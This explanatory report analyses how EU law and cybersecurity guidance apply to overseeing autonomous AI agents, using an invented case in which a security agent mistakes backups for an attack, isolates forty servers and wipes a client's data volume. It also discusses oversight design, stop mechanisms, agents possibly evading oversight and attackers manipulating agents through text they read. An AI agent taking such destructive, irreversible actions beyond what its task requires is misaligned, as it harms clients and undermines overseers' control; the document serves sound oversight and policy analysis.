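| Agent that keeps a power grid stable and can disconnect lines | Yes, if the deployer is a critical entity | It only forecasts demand, and separate systems handle safety |
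| Coding agent that edits a customer's database | No. Annex III does not list software maintenance. | Its developer sells it for a listed use as well |
| Agent that sifts CVs | Yes, under the employment heading | It only reformats the documents and evaluates nobody |
| General office agent | Yes, unless its developer consistently excludes high-risk uses | Clear exclusions in all of the developer's materials |

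The answer for the invented agent stays the same even if the hosting company is a critical entity. Any other purposes the developer has added matter more. For example, some companies use security software to identify employees who might leak data. If an agent scores employees' behaviour for this purpose, it comes close to the part of Annex III on monitoring and evaluating staff. The cybersecurity exclusion would be of little help there because it belongs to a different heading.

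A coding agent is not necessarily high-risk just because it can delete a production database, but the software it writes may be. If a contractor uses the agent to write a program that ranks job applicants with AI, that program is a separate AI system with its own purpose, and whoever supplies it under their own name is its provider.

The CV-sifting agent is the most clearly high-risk of the five. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) also treats an agent for performance management as high-risk. The CV-sifting agent is still high-risk even if it only recommends candidates, a recruiter makes the final choice, and it has no access to anything it could break.

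The general office agent is high-risk if its developer excludes no uses, even if it only books meetings and summarises emails. Its operator would then need to arrange human oversight, while the operator of the security agent would not, even though that agent wipes disks.

### The dates and the systems already in use

According to the European Parliament and Council, the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Lawmakers delayed the original dates by sixteen and twelve months respectively, mainly because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

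The Omnibus also changed the treatment of systems already on the market. Under the new Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system sold or put into service before they take effect only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The cut-off is now 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and presumably 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I. The May draft still gives the outdated cut-off of 2 August 2026.

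The exemption covers a whole type and model. If a developer lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk agent in November 2027, it can keep selling copies after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. This gives developers a reason to launch early. An operator who buys an agent in 2029 therefore cannot assume that it complies with the high-risk rules and needs to ask when the first copy went on sale.

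Agents may not keep the exemption for long, because developers often replace the underlying model. It is unclear under the Omnibus whether a new model counts as a significant change in design. It probably does if the agent then plans its work differently or needs different limits, while a minor security fix probably doesn't.

In the invented case, the agent wipes the volume about nine months before the first of the new dates, so the operator would have had no oversight duty under the Act even if the agent had been high-risk. The operator could also have kept using the same design after December 2027 without taking on that duty.

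Providers and deployers of a high-risk system intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if its design has not changed. A city council that has used the same CV-sifting agent since 2026 must therefore have human oversight in place by then.

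## What the human-oversight duty requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers to appoint those people and to monitor the system. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and not before 2 December 2027, so the security agent in the invented case falls outside them. The agent's operator can still use the articles as a model, and a client can ask for the same measures in its contract.

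### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Natural persons are human beings, so a developer does not satisfy the article just by adding a second AI to watch the first.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Financial loss is not listed, so Article 14 would not be aimed at the danger of a high-risk agent bankrupting a client without endangering anyone's health, safety or rights. It is less clear whether the aim covers the family photographs in the invented case, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU.

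Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An agent that changes settings by itself therefore needs more oversight than one that only suggests changes. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider might build the agent so that it cannot wipe disks and instruct the deployer to keep a trained analyst on duty at night.

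Recital 73 in the Act's preamble adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override. For an agent, this is a reason to enforce limits through access rights and ordinary code rather than rely only on a written instruction, such as one to leave backups alone, which the model may not follow.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers, the people assigned to the task, must be able to do:

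- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details can differ from system to system.

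Paragraph 5 contains the only two-person confirmation rule, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act does not require two approvers for an agent that isolates servers or edits databases.

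### The five abilities at 300 steps a minute

Suppose the invented security agent were high-risk and took 300 steps a minute on the client's network. An overseer who spent ten seconds on each step would need 50 minutes to review one minute of the agent's work, so the operator would need 50 overseers on every shift to keep up.

To understand the agent's limitations, the overseers need the developer to tell them about its known weaknesses, for example that it sometimes mistakes backup jobs for data theft. An analyst who knows this will check the backup schedule when an alarm goes off at night. To monitor the agent, the overseers need a screen that separates the few steps that change something from the many that only read data. They also need a warning when totals are unusual, such as when the agent has isolated forty servers, whatever its reasons.

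Article 14 mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations, because a busy person may accept advice without checking it. When an agent acts by itself, the same bias can lead the overseer to do nothing. After a hundred correct alarms, an analyst may not check the next one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that deployers and affected people may wrongly assume that a human will always catch the system's errors, and so rely too much on the system. A client could make the same mistake by neglecting its own backups because the operator has someone watching the agent.

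The output that overseers have to interpret is mostly commands. An analyst can easily read a command to isolate a server, but to judge whether it is justified, they need to see the evidence behind it, such as which account copied the files and where they went. The agent's own explanation is too unreliable to use instead. In March, a display showing that the files were going to the client's own backup storage would probably have exposed the mistake.

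Because the Act's wording is "disregard, override or reverse", the developer does not have to make every action reversible. But if an action is irreversible, the analyst must be able to override it before it takes effect. An analyst can reverse the isolation of a server by reconnecting it, although the client's customers lose service in the meantime. A wiped volume cannot be restored without a copy. If the agent wipes a volume within a second of deciding to, and there is no copy, the analyst cannot disregard, override or reverse that decision. To prevent this, the developer could make the agent copy the volume first, impose a waiting period or leave out the wiping tool.

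The analyst has to be able to stop the agent quickly. If the analyst takes two minutes to notice a problem and press the stop button, the agent takes another 600 steps. The button also has to stop any commands still running on servers and any other agents that this one has started. A safe state is harder to define. If the agent halts after isolating half the servers, those servers stay offline, but reconnecting them automatically could let a real attacker back in. The developer and the operator need to decide beforehand what state the agent should leave the network in.

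### Does a person have to approve each action?

The Act does not require a person to approve each of an agent's actions. Article 14(3) makes oversight depend on the system's level of autonomy, which would make little sense if high-risk systems could never act on their own. Overseers must be able to reverse a system's output, which implies that the system can act before anyone reviews it. Recital 73 describes mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", so they may decide not to intervene.

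The rule on biometric identification supports this reading. Lawmakers expressly prohibited any action or decision until two people have confirmed the match, and they wrote nothing similar for other systems. Paragraphs 1 to 4 contain no duty to obtain even one person's approval, so the rule does not simply add a second person to an approval that every high-risk system already needs.

Oversight must be commensurate with the risk, so an individual action may still need prior approval if it is both dangerous and irreversible. For example, a high-risk agent that can cut off a hospital's electricity probably needs a person's approval before doing so, even if it can read sensor data without it.

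"Effective" in paragraph 1 also requires more than a formal arrangement. It must at least mean that the overseer can notice a problem, understand it and act before harm is done. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works in practice.

An agent with a stop button would pass a checklist that requires one, but it might fail a drill that tests whether an analyst can stop it in time. An agent that isolates a server every three seconds will have isolated 40 after two minutes, so an analyst who takes three minutes to respond is too late to prevent this. Article 14 does not specify a response time. The EDPS warns that rules based on overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear duties. Until someone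 clarifies how quickly an analyst must respond, the results of regular drills are probably the best evidence an operator can show an authority.

### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions, and must monitor it on the basis of those instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If it has reason to think that even use that follows the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

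The overseers' authority needs particular attention when the agent works on another company's systems. The operator is usually the deployer, so its analysts are the overseers. They lack the necessary authority if they have to phone the client for permission before stopping the agent, and they can't reverse the agent's disconnection of a server if they have no credentials to reconnect it. The operator and the client should agree on stopping rights and credentials before the agent starts. A client that wants its own staff to be able to stop the agent must negotiate for this, because Article 26 gives no role to a client that is not a deployer.

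Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the deployer's duties are too weak, because providers have to specify oversight measures but deployers do not have to carry them out. The claim about deployers seems wrong, or at least overstated, because the provider's measures belong in the instructions for use, which the deployer must follow. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which would make little sense if deployers could ignore those measures.

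Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the duty to monitor depends on what the instructions contain. If an agent's developer only tells operators to "monitor regularly", they can comply without achieving much. A buyer should therefore ask for instructions that state which warnings need a response and how quickly.

A related duty, in Article 4, applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened it, so companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. In March 2027, this is almost the only part of the Act that concerns the competence of the analysts in the invented case.

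### The fines

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current penalties. A provider that fails to design for oversight, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms and the next size up, which the Act calls small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A small security firm with a turnover of 10 million euros could be fined at most 300,000 euros, while a group with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 60 million.

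Authorities must take all relevant circumstances into account. Osborne Clarke's text lists several, including the damage, the number of people affected, any negligence, the technical and organisational measures in place, and whether the company reported the breach itself. A well-documented drill could therefore reduce a fine. Running a high-risk agent without assigning anyone to oversee it is itself a breach.

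### Whether anyone can oversee an agent this way

Gardhouse and colleagues object mainly to Article 14 itself. They argue that it presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents, because overseers would have to understand an agent's behaviour in real time and be able to halt or reverse its actions.

Agents can work much faster than people and interact with other agents, which makes them harder to follow. A kill switch triggered by certain events only works if somebody anticipated those events. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and after some actions there isn't one. The developer must help overseers understand the agent, but may know too little about the underlying model, because the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough detail. Oversight also costs money and can remove the advantage of using an agent.

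The article opens with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A series of bad decisions meant the machine had lost money by the end of the month. Someone approving each sale separately could easily have missed the pattern.

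To get around the problem of speed, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing much of the oversight before and after the agent's run. Beforehand, the principal (the person or company the agent works for) would write down its purposes, what the agent may and may not do, which values the agent should weigh when the rules give no answer, and when it must hand over to a human. The agent would then work within this "normative agenda". Afterwards, the principal would compare the agent's records with the agenda and revise the agenda for the next run.

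Baum and colleagues give the example of a secretary agent that declines meetings on behalf of the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, but most of them affect students who need supervision. She would not notice this by checking refusals one at a time, but she could see it by reviewing the whole week and then change the agenda. They think this kind of oversight is arguably in line with Article 14, and they want it to complement intervention during the run, which the agenda's hand-over conditions would trigger.

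The criticism is least convincing when applied to halting an agent. An agent on a client's network acts through credentials, which the operator or the client can revoke without the model's cooperation. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may produce agents that evade oversight, which is a good reason to keep the stop mechanism outside the model. An automatic switch does not need to anticipate every situation if it reacts to the effects of the agent's actions. For example, a limit of five isolated servers in ten minutes works regardless of the agent's reasoning.

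Some actions cannot be undone, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. If an agent sends confidential data to a stranger, a backup cannot reverse the disclosure. But this is mainly an argument for withholding tools that can do this from agents, or for requiring approval before agents use them, and Article 14 allows both.

Their best point is that when an agent takes 300 steps a minute, overseers can only read summaries in real time, and if a summary omits the step that matters, nobody will intervene. Article 14 requires overseers to be able to "duly monitor" the system, but not to follow every step. An agent whose most dangerous steps don't appear on the overseer's screen would fail even this standard.

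The proposal by Baum and colleagues would have partly helped in March. If the agenda had prohibited wiping and the agent's access rights had enforced this, the volume would have survived even if nobody had been monitoring the agent. A rule requiring the agent to ask a human before changing a backup job would not have helped, because the agent did not recognise that it was dealing with one. Agendas therefore work better when they limit actions than when they rely on the agent's judgement. Reviewing the records afterwards could not have restored the volume, but it might have protected the operator's next client.

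Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, and to intervene in its operation, so planning and review alone are not enough. With the agenda, the analysts need not read thousands of harmless steps, but someone must still be available when the agent hands over to a human, even at night.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control if people produce them only to satisfy a regulator. Their account leaves out cases with several principals, which are common when agents work on clients' systems. The operator may want the agent to isolate any suspicious server at once, while the client may prefer to keep its servers running until a person has checked. One agenda cannot satisfy both, so the two companies have to agree on a rule beforehand.

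According to Baum and colleagues, when harm occurs, the principal has to explain and justify the agenda, even if the principal did nothing wrong. If the agent's technology failed to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider has to answer as well. This duty to answer is accountability. Baum and colleagues leave open who has to pay.

Effective oversight seems possible for an agent that has few dangerous tools, limits enforced outside the model and a person on call who can stop it. The criticism is much harder to answer for an agent with unrestricted administrator access. If nobody can oversee such an agent effectively, Article 14 in practice prohibits its sale for high-risk uses.

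### The harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn these general requirements into technical specifications. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but providers can also prove compliance in other ways. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards for the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that its members come largely from industry. The Commission can issue its own specifications if the process fails.

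The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers human oversight, logging and transparency. According to Nannini and colleagues, it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026 and had not reached the public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the AI Act standards in the fourth quarter of 2026 and decided to publish six of the most delayed ones directly after a positive enquiry vote. Gardhouse and colleagues, whose article takes account of the July 2026 Omnibus, still expected the standards in that quarter.

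The draft standards do not treat agents as a separate category, but parts of them are relevant to agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy, and that the draft on cybersecurity identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. They could not quote the confidential draft for Article 14, so they infer from the Act that any standard for that article must also deal with systems that take many steps without a person involved. They also cite a report by The Future Society, which found that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". *Regulating AI Agents* has three authors, two of whom work for that organisation, so the two criticisms are not independent.

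Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14 for companies to use until the standards are ready. Authorities in other countries do not have to follow it.

The finished standards may still leave the most practical questions open. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the standard on accuracy gives metrics and methods but no threshold for when a system is accurate enough to sell. If the standard on oversight is similar, a developer will know that its agent needs a stop function but not how quickly that function must work. The operator and the client would then have to agree on a time limit.

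## What cybersecurity strategies and agencies expect

The AI Act does not require anyone to supervise a pure security agent, so its operator and client have to look elsewhere for standards. Governments discuss AI in cybersecurity in national strategies, advice from their security agencies and network security laws. These documents differ in authority and don't all agree.

### Plans, advice and law

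A national cybersecurity strategy sets out what a government intends to fund, which laws it wants to pass or repeal, and what it hopes companies will do. No authority can fine a company for ignoring the strategy, but it often shows which laws may be coming.

Agency guidance is advice from a government's specialists to companies. Like cybersecurity strategies, it is voluntary, but it is much more specific. A client can copy it into a contract, and a court may compare an operator's conduct with it when deciding whether the operator was careful.

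Only binding law lets an authority order changes or impose fines. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly. An EU directive works through the laws that each member state passes, so the details can differ between countries.

The American and European cybersecurity plans favour automation and contain almost nothing about approving high-consequence actions. The main agency guidance, by contrast, recommends that a person approve such actions beforehand. EU cybersecurity law has no rule specifically for agents and leaves companies to manage the risk with appropriate measures.

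### The American strategy of March 2026

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) has only five pages of substantive text, according to Digital Watch's *The US releases national cyber strategy, prioritising offense and AI*. The article reports that officials called the strategy intentionally high-level, with more detailed guidance to follow.

The White House cybersecurity strategy covers agents under the fifth of its six headings, on emerging technologies. The White House promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Disruption here means interfering with an attacker's network. The government also wants AI tools that detect, divert and deceive attackers, and AI-powered security for federal networks.

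"Securely" is the only word in that promise that limits how an agent may act. The strategy doesn't mention human approval or specify which actions an agent may take alone or who is responsible for mistaken ones.

An operator cannot treat these omissions as permission. If its agent wipes a client's disk, the operator cannot defend itself against a contract claim by citing the government's wish for rapid adoption. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026), a note by an American association for technology in higher education, concludes that the strategy imposes no new regulatory obligations on the association's members. The strategy also leaves everyone's existing obligations in place.

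The strategy's promise to "address liability" appears in a sentence about streamlining regulation and reducing the cost of compliance. The strategy doesn't specify whose liability, or whether it should increase or decrease.

The Biden administration's strategy of March 2023 was far more definite, proposing to shift liability to software makers that fail to take reasonable precautions. It called for a law that would stop makers with market power from excluding this liability by contract, and would shield makers that follow secure development practices. Under such a law, an American client might have had a claim against the developer of a badly secured agent, even if the developer's standard terms excluded liability.

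The Trump administration's cyber strategy differs from earlier government policy on software liability. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) states that each of the six pillars mirrors earlier policy, which may be true of the general headings. The new promise on liability appears among plans to relieve companies of burdens, so it could well mean protecting them from claims. Drafting a contract on that assumption would be premature until there is a bill to read.

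### Britain, Australia and Japan

Britain has no current cybersecurity strategy for its wider economy. Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reports that the government first promised the plan by the end of 2025, postponed it in July 2026 and again in November, and now aims to publish it on 9 December. Officials have not disclosed its contents. A separate plan from the technology ministry, DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), sets expectations for government organisations, not for private operators with private clients.

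The British government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national defence system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government and critical infrastructure networks. Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* describes a plan by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, to use "red" agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against attacks in real time. A further £40 million will pay for a National Agentic Security Unit to deal with threats from autonomous agents.

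If a Cyber Shield agent fixed a hospital's software, someone would have to decide whether it may install a fix without asking the hospital, and who is responsible if the fix breaks something. The same questions apply to a security firm's agent. The budget commitments that Martin describes don't settle either question.

Britain may return to the question of liability that the Americans have left vague. The October 2026 budget promised a consultation in 2027 on where liability for cyber breaches should sit. Martin (2026) points out in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that this is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and that it is unclear whether ministers want a right to compensation, new duties for software sellers, or both. The consultation is about insecure technology. Even an ambitious reform could leave out the invented case, because an agent wiping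 a volume by mistake, without any attacker, may not count as a "cyber breach".

Australia's current strategy dates from November 2023, before companies commonly gave agents credentials on other firms' systems. Its cybersecurity agency's newer advice on agents, described below, is a better guide to what Australia expects. Japan's most relevant text is a 2025 law on active cyber defence, which allows the police and the military to enter and disable computers used in attacks. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, except in emergencies. The law concerns the state, not security firms, but it shows that a government can want fast cyber operations and still require prior approval for the most intrusive ones.

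### The EU's Action Plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2026) is also not a law. It mainly covers who tests the most capable AI models before release, how European organisations get access to them, and how Europe can build its own.

Three of its nine key actions could affect an operator directly. From the third quarter of 2026, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is to issue guidance on integrating AI securely into cybersecurity operations. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to set up a secure platform by the end of the year where companies can test an AI system on simulated networks before using it on real infrastructure. The Commission also plans training modules for security staff who use AI.

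The testing platform is the most useful of these for addressing high-consequence actions. Testers could use a simulated network with ordinary nightly backups to find out whether an agent mistakes the backups for data theft, without risking anyone's files. But participants must pay their own costs and remain responsible for their testing methods, so a good result would not transfer responsibility to ENISA.

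The plan does not specify when an agent may act alone, which actions need a person's consent or who pays for a mistake. The Commission wants to fund automated remediation and "self-healing" systems, which repair themselves, but sets no conditions for their use on a client's network. ENISA's guidance might address these omissions.

A footnote in the plan describes AI systems used in critical infrastructure as high-risk without mentioning the exclusion for systems used solely for cybersecurity. This simplification does not change the classification of a security agent.

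### The joint guidance of six agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is much more practical. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the American agencies CISA and NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April.

The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- **Privilege risks** arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and can then use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments.
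- **Design and configuration risks** come from poor choices at the start, such as checking an agent's permissions only once, when it starts up, and never again.
- **Behaviour risks** cover agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted. An agent told to keep a system running might switch off security updates because they require a restart.
- **Structural risks** come from the connections between agents and tools, through which one error can spread.
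- **Accountability risks** arise when several agents contribute to a decision and the records are too fragmented to show which of them caused the error.

The mistake in the invented case is mainly a behaviour risk, but excessive privilege made it expensive.

The agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The most sensible reading is that an agent should do low-risk work on its own and get a person's approval before doing anything riskier. The section on design supports this, since it recommends controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. A literal reading would rule out most agents that isolate servers for clients, and would make the same document's detailed advice on approving dangerous actions pointless.

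This caution fits badly with the American strategy. In March the White House promised rapid adoption of agents for network defence, and within two months two American agencies were advising companies to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. A government can do both if it adopts agents quickly for safe tasks, but "scaling" defence and disruption does not sound like low-risk work. An American security firm could find support for either approach in its government's documents. It would be wiser to follow the guidance because it is specific enough to act on.

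#### Who should do what

Each chapter of recommendations names its main audience. "Vendors" are companies that sell agents, and in the usual chain the developer is one.

| Chapter | Main audience | Recommendations that matter on a client's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Points at which a person can watch, interrupt or approve; a separate identity for every agent |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Tests in an isolated environment; a way back to an earlier version; a fixed list of permitted tools |
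| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Access in stages; written rules on legal accountability; explicit prohibitions |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Approval of high-impact actions; constant monitoring; the narrowest possible privileges |

No chapter mentions the client of a service firm, which is odd because the client issues the credentials. The appendix recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, and access limited to only the resources, operations and times needed. A client can insist on both without knowing how the agent is designed.

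#### Gradual deployment

The agencies advise operators to extend an agent's access and independence in steps, and to evaluate it continuously to decide whether to give it more freedom or take some away. A security agent might spend the first few weeks only reading logs and raising alarms. It could then isolate laptops, which are easier to spare than servers, and later a few servers.

This only works if the agent encounters ordinary events during the early stages. A client whose largest backup runs once a quarter should not promote the agent after two uneventful weeks. The operator also needs to repeat at least part of the process when the developer replaces the underlying model, because the earlier evaluation was of a different agent.

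#### Accountability

The agencies advise vendors and operators to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies and clearly assign responsibility for errors. They do not recommend how to divide that responsibility between operator, developer and client. They also assume that a policy can settle who is responsible, which is true only within one company. An operator can use an internal policy to make its head of security answer for the agent, but not to make the client bear a loss.

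#### Human approval

The guidance is clearest that operators should prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions without prior human approval. Such actions include resetting systems and deleting critical records. A person should also review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. Whoever designs or operates the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

To make that decision, the operator should classify actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and whether they can be reversed. In their advice on development, the agencies also suggest requiring several AI agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents gives limited protection if they all use the same model, because they may all make the same mistake, such as taking a backup for an attack.

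The agencies also recommend that an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. This does not catch mistakes the agent is unaware of, such as the one in the invented case.

### What NIS2 requires of operator and client

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, applies to organisations in 18 sectors. The European Commission lists eleven of these as the most critical, including ICT service management, which covers managed security firms, and digital infrastructure, which includes cloud and data-centre services and will often cover a hosting company. The directive does not cover most small companies. The organisations it covers have the same duties whether or not they use AI, and whether or not an agent is high-risk under the AI Act.

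Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive requires essential and important entities to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to their network and information systems. These measures include incident handling, access control, backups, disaster recovery and supply chain security. An agent with administrator credentials can affect nearly all of these. Operators have to manage the risk that the agent poses to the service they sell, and clients have to manage the risk of giving an operator access.

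NIS2 defines an "incident" as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so a defensive agent that takes servers offline by mistake causes an incident, just as a break-in does. A serious incident can trigger reporting duties.

Under the supply-chain duty, a client must consider the weaknesses and security practices of its direct suppliers, including the operator, and the operator must do the same for the agent's developer. The preamble calls for particular care in choosing a managed security firm, because such firms are closely integrated into their clients' operations. A client that never asked what the operator's agent can delete would have trouble showing that it had taken this care.

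Article 20 requires the management body of each organisation to approve the cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training. Member states must ensure that members of that body can be held liable if the organisation breaches Article 21. A board can delegate the work but has to know enough to approve it. It is therefore a poor answer for a client's directors to say that they bought a security service, even though the AI Act may give the client no role.

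The maximum fine must be at least 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for "essential" organisations, and 7 million euros or 1.4 per cent for "important" ones. A company's group depends largely on its size and sector.

NIS2 does not require a person to approve individual actions. An operator could argue that a strict cap on isolations is a proportionate measure, and an authority might agree. The operator would find it much harder to defend letting an agent delete data with neither approval nor technical limits. The Commission wants national authorities to consider the risks from advanced AI in their supervision. It is also urging member states to finish transposing and implementing the directive, so an operator with clients in several countries needs to check the national law in each.

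### The Cyber Resilience Act and DORA

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software products to build in security and to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. According to the European Commission, the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, although manufacturers already have some reporting duties.

The duties fall mainly on the developer. Software that an operator installs on a client's servers is likely to count as a product, while an agent that exists only as an online service may not be covered unless it is part of a product. An operator that only uses the agent is not a manufacturer. It can become one if it sells the agent under its own name, or if it substantially modifies the agent and then supplies it to others. An operator can become a provider under the AI Act in much the same way.

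The Cyber Resilience Act will help protect clients from agents that ship with weak default settings or that attackers can easily take over. It will help less with agents that make wrong decisions. An agent that mistakes a backup for an attack may contain no vulnerability that an outsider could exploit, so its developer could meet the Act's security requirements and still sell it.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A financial firm that hires a technology supplier remains fully responsible for complying with the regulation, and its management body is ultimately responsible for technology risk. The firm must have backup and recovery procedures. Its contracts must, among other things, require suppliers to help after an incident connected with their service, either free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand.

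A bank therefore cannot transfer responsibility for an agent to the security firm that runs it. A hosting company that serves banks will also have DORA terms in its contracts with them, and the banks may want to know which subcontractors have agents on the servers that hold their data.

### Machine speed or human approval

The argument for fast defensive agents is that attackers can use agents too, and an attack that once took days may take minutes. In the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, the British security minister Dan Jarvis argues for systems that find and fix weaknesses "at a speed and scale no human can match". SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) reports that the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wants to build agents into "machine speed cyber defense".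 If an intruder is encrypting a hospital's files at night, an agent that waits for someone to read an alert and approve a response fails to protect those files, even if it follows the approval rule.

Waiting for human approval can also cause harm. If a person takes twenty minutes to approve the isolation of an infected server, the infection can spread to others. A client that requires approval for every action may be accepting losses from attacks to avoid losses from downtime, and a successful attack can do far more damage than taking a server offline for an hour.

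One argument for human approval is that the agent itself can do harm. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted by Professional Security, supports Cyber Shield and expects defenders who work at human speed to struggle. But he warns that in critical environments, such as medical systems and industrial control systems, the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack. His warning deserves some weight because his company sells security products and has no obvious interest in slowing the market.

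Attackers can also exploit an agent's speed. If an agent isolates servers whenever it detects a certain pattern, an attacker who can imitate that pattern can use the agent to shut down the client's business. The joint guidance warns that attackers can manipulate agents through the text and data the agents read. A person who asks why forty servers need isolating at once gives the client some protection, provided they have enough time and information.

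Neither the strategies nor the guidance includes figures on how many attacks faster agents have stopped or how many mistakes approvals have prevented, so the choice of policy has to depend mostly on the kind of action involved. Speed matters most for containing an attack, and containment is usually reversible. Deleting data is rarely urgent once the affected server is off the network, because an intruder who has lost the connection can't copy anything more. An operator can therefore let an agent contain a threat quickly but require it to wait for approval before destroying anything. Most of the apparent conflict between the strategies and the guidance disappears if "machine speed" applies only to containment.

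Reconnecting a hospital's server is easy, but it does not undo any harm to patients while the server was offline. A series of small isolations can also add up to a shutdown that nobody would have approved as a whole. For such actions, the operator and the client have to compare the likely harm from waiting with the likely harm from a mistake, and the result will be different for a web shop and a water company.

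### The rules in the invented case

The American strategy and the EU's Action Plan impose no duties on anyone in the invented case. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act do not yet apply in March 2027, and DORA matters only if the hosting company has financial firms among its customers. NIS2 applies to both the operator and the client if they are large enough and the client provides a service the directive covers.

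The loss of the servers and the volume is then an incident under NIS2, even though there was no attacker. An authority could ask the operator why a security agent had permission to wipe volumes and who had assessed that risk. It could ask the client whether its management had approved the arrangement, and whether there were backups the agent could not reach. Either or both companies could be in breach. But a fine goes to the state, so it would not reduce the client's loss of 900,000 euros or pay for the photographs.

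If the operator had followed the joint guidance, the agent would probably not have deleted the volume. Deleting a client's data is a high-impact action, so the agent would have had to wait for a person to approve it. A trial period in which the agent could only raise alarms might also have exposed its mistake about backups, if a similar backup had run during that time.

The decision to isolate forty servers is harder to judge. Operators buy such agents to take quick, reversible steps like isolating one suspicious server, but isolating forty stops much of a hosting company's business. The six agencies would let the operator decide how many servers the agent may isolate before it has to ask a person.

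## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Baum and colleagues point out that requiring a person's consent before every step would defeat the autonomy that makes an agent worth using. The AI Act would not require this even for a high-risk agent, and the joint guidance that the NSA announced reserves prior approval for high-impact actions. Before the agent goes into service, the operator and the client therefore have to decide for themselves which of its actions need approval.

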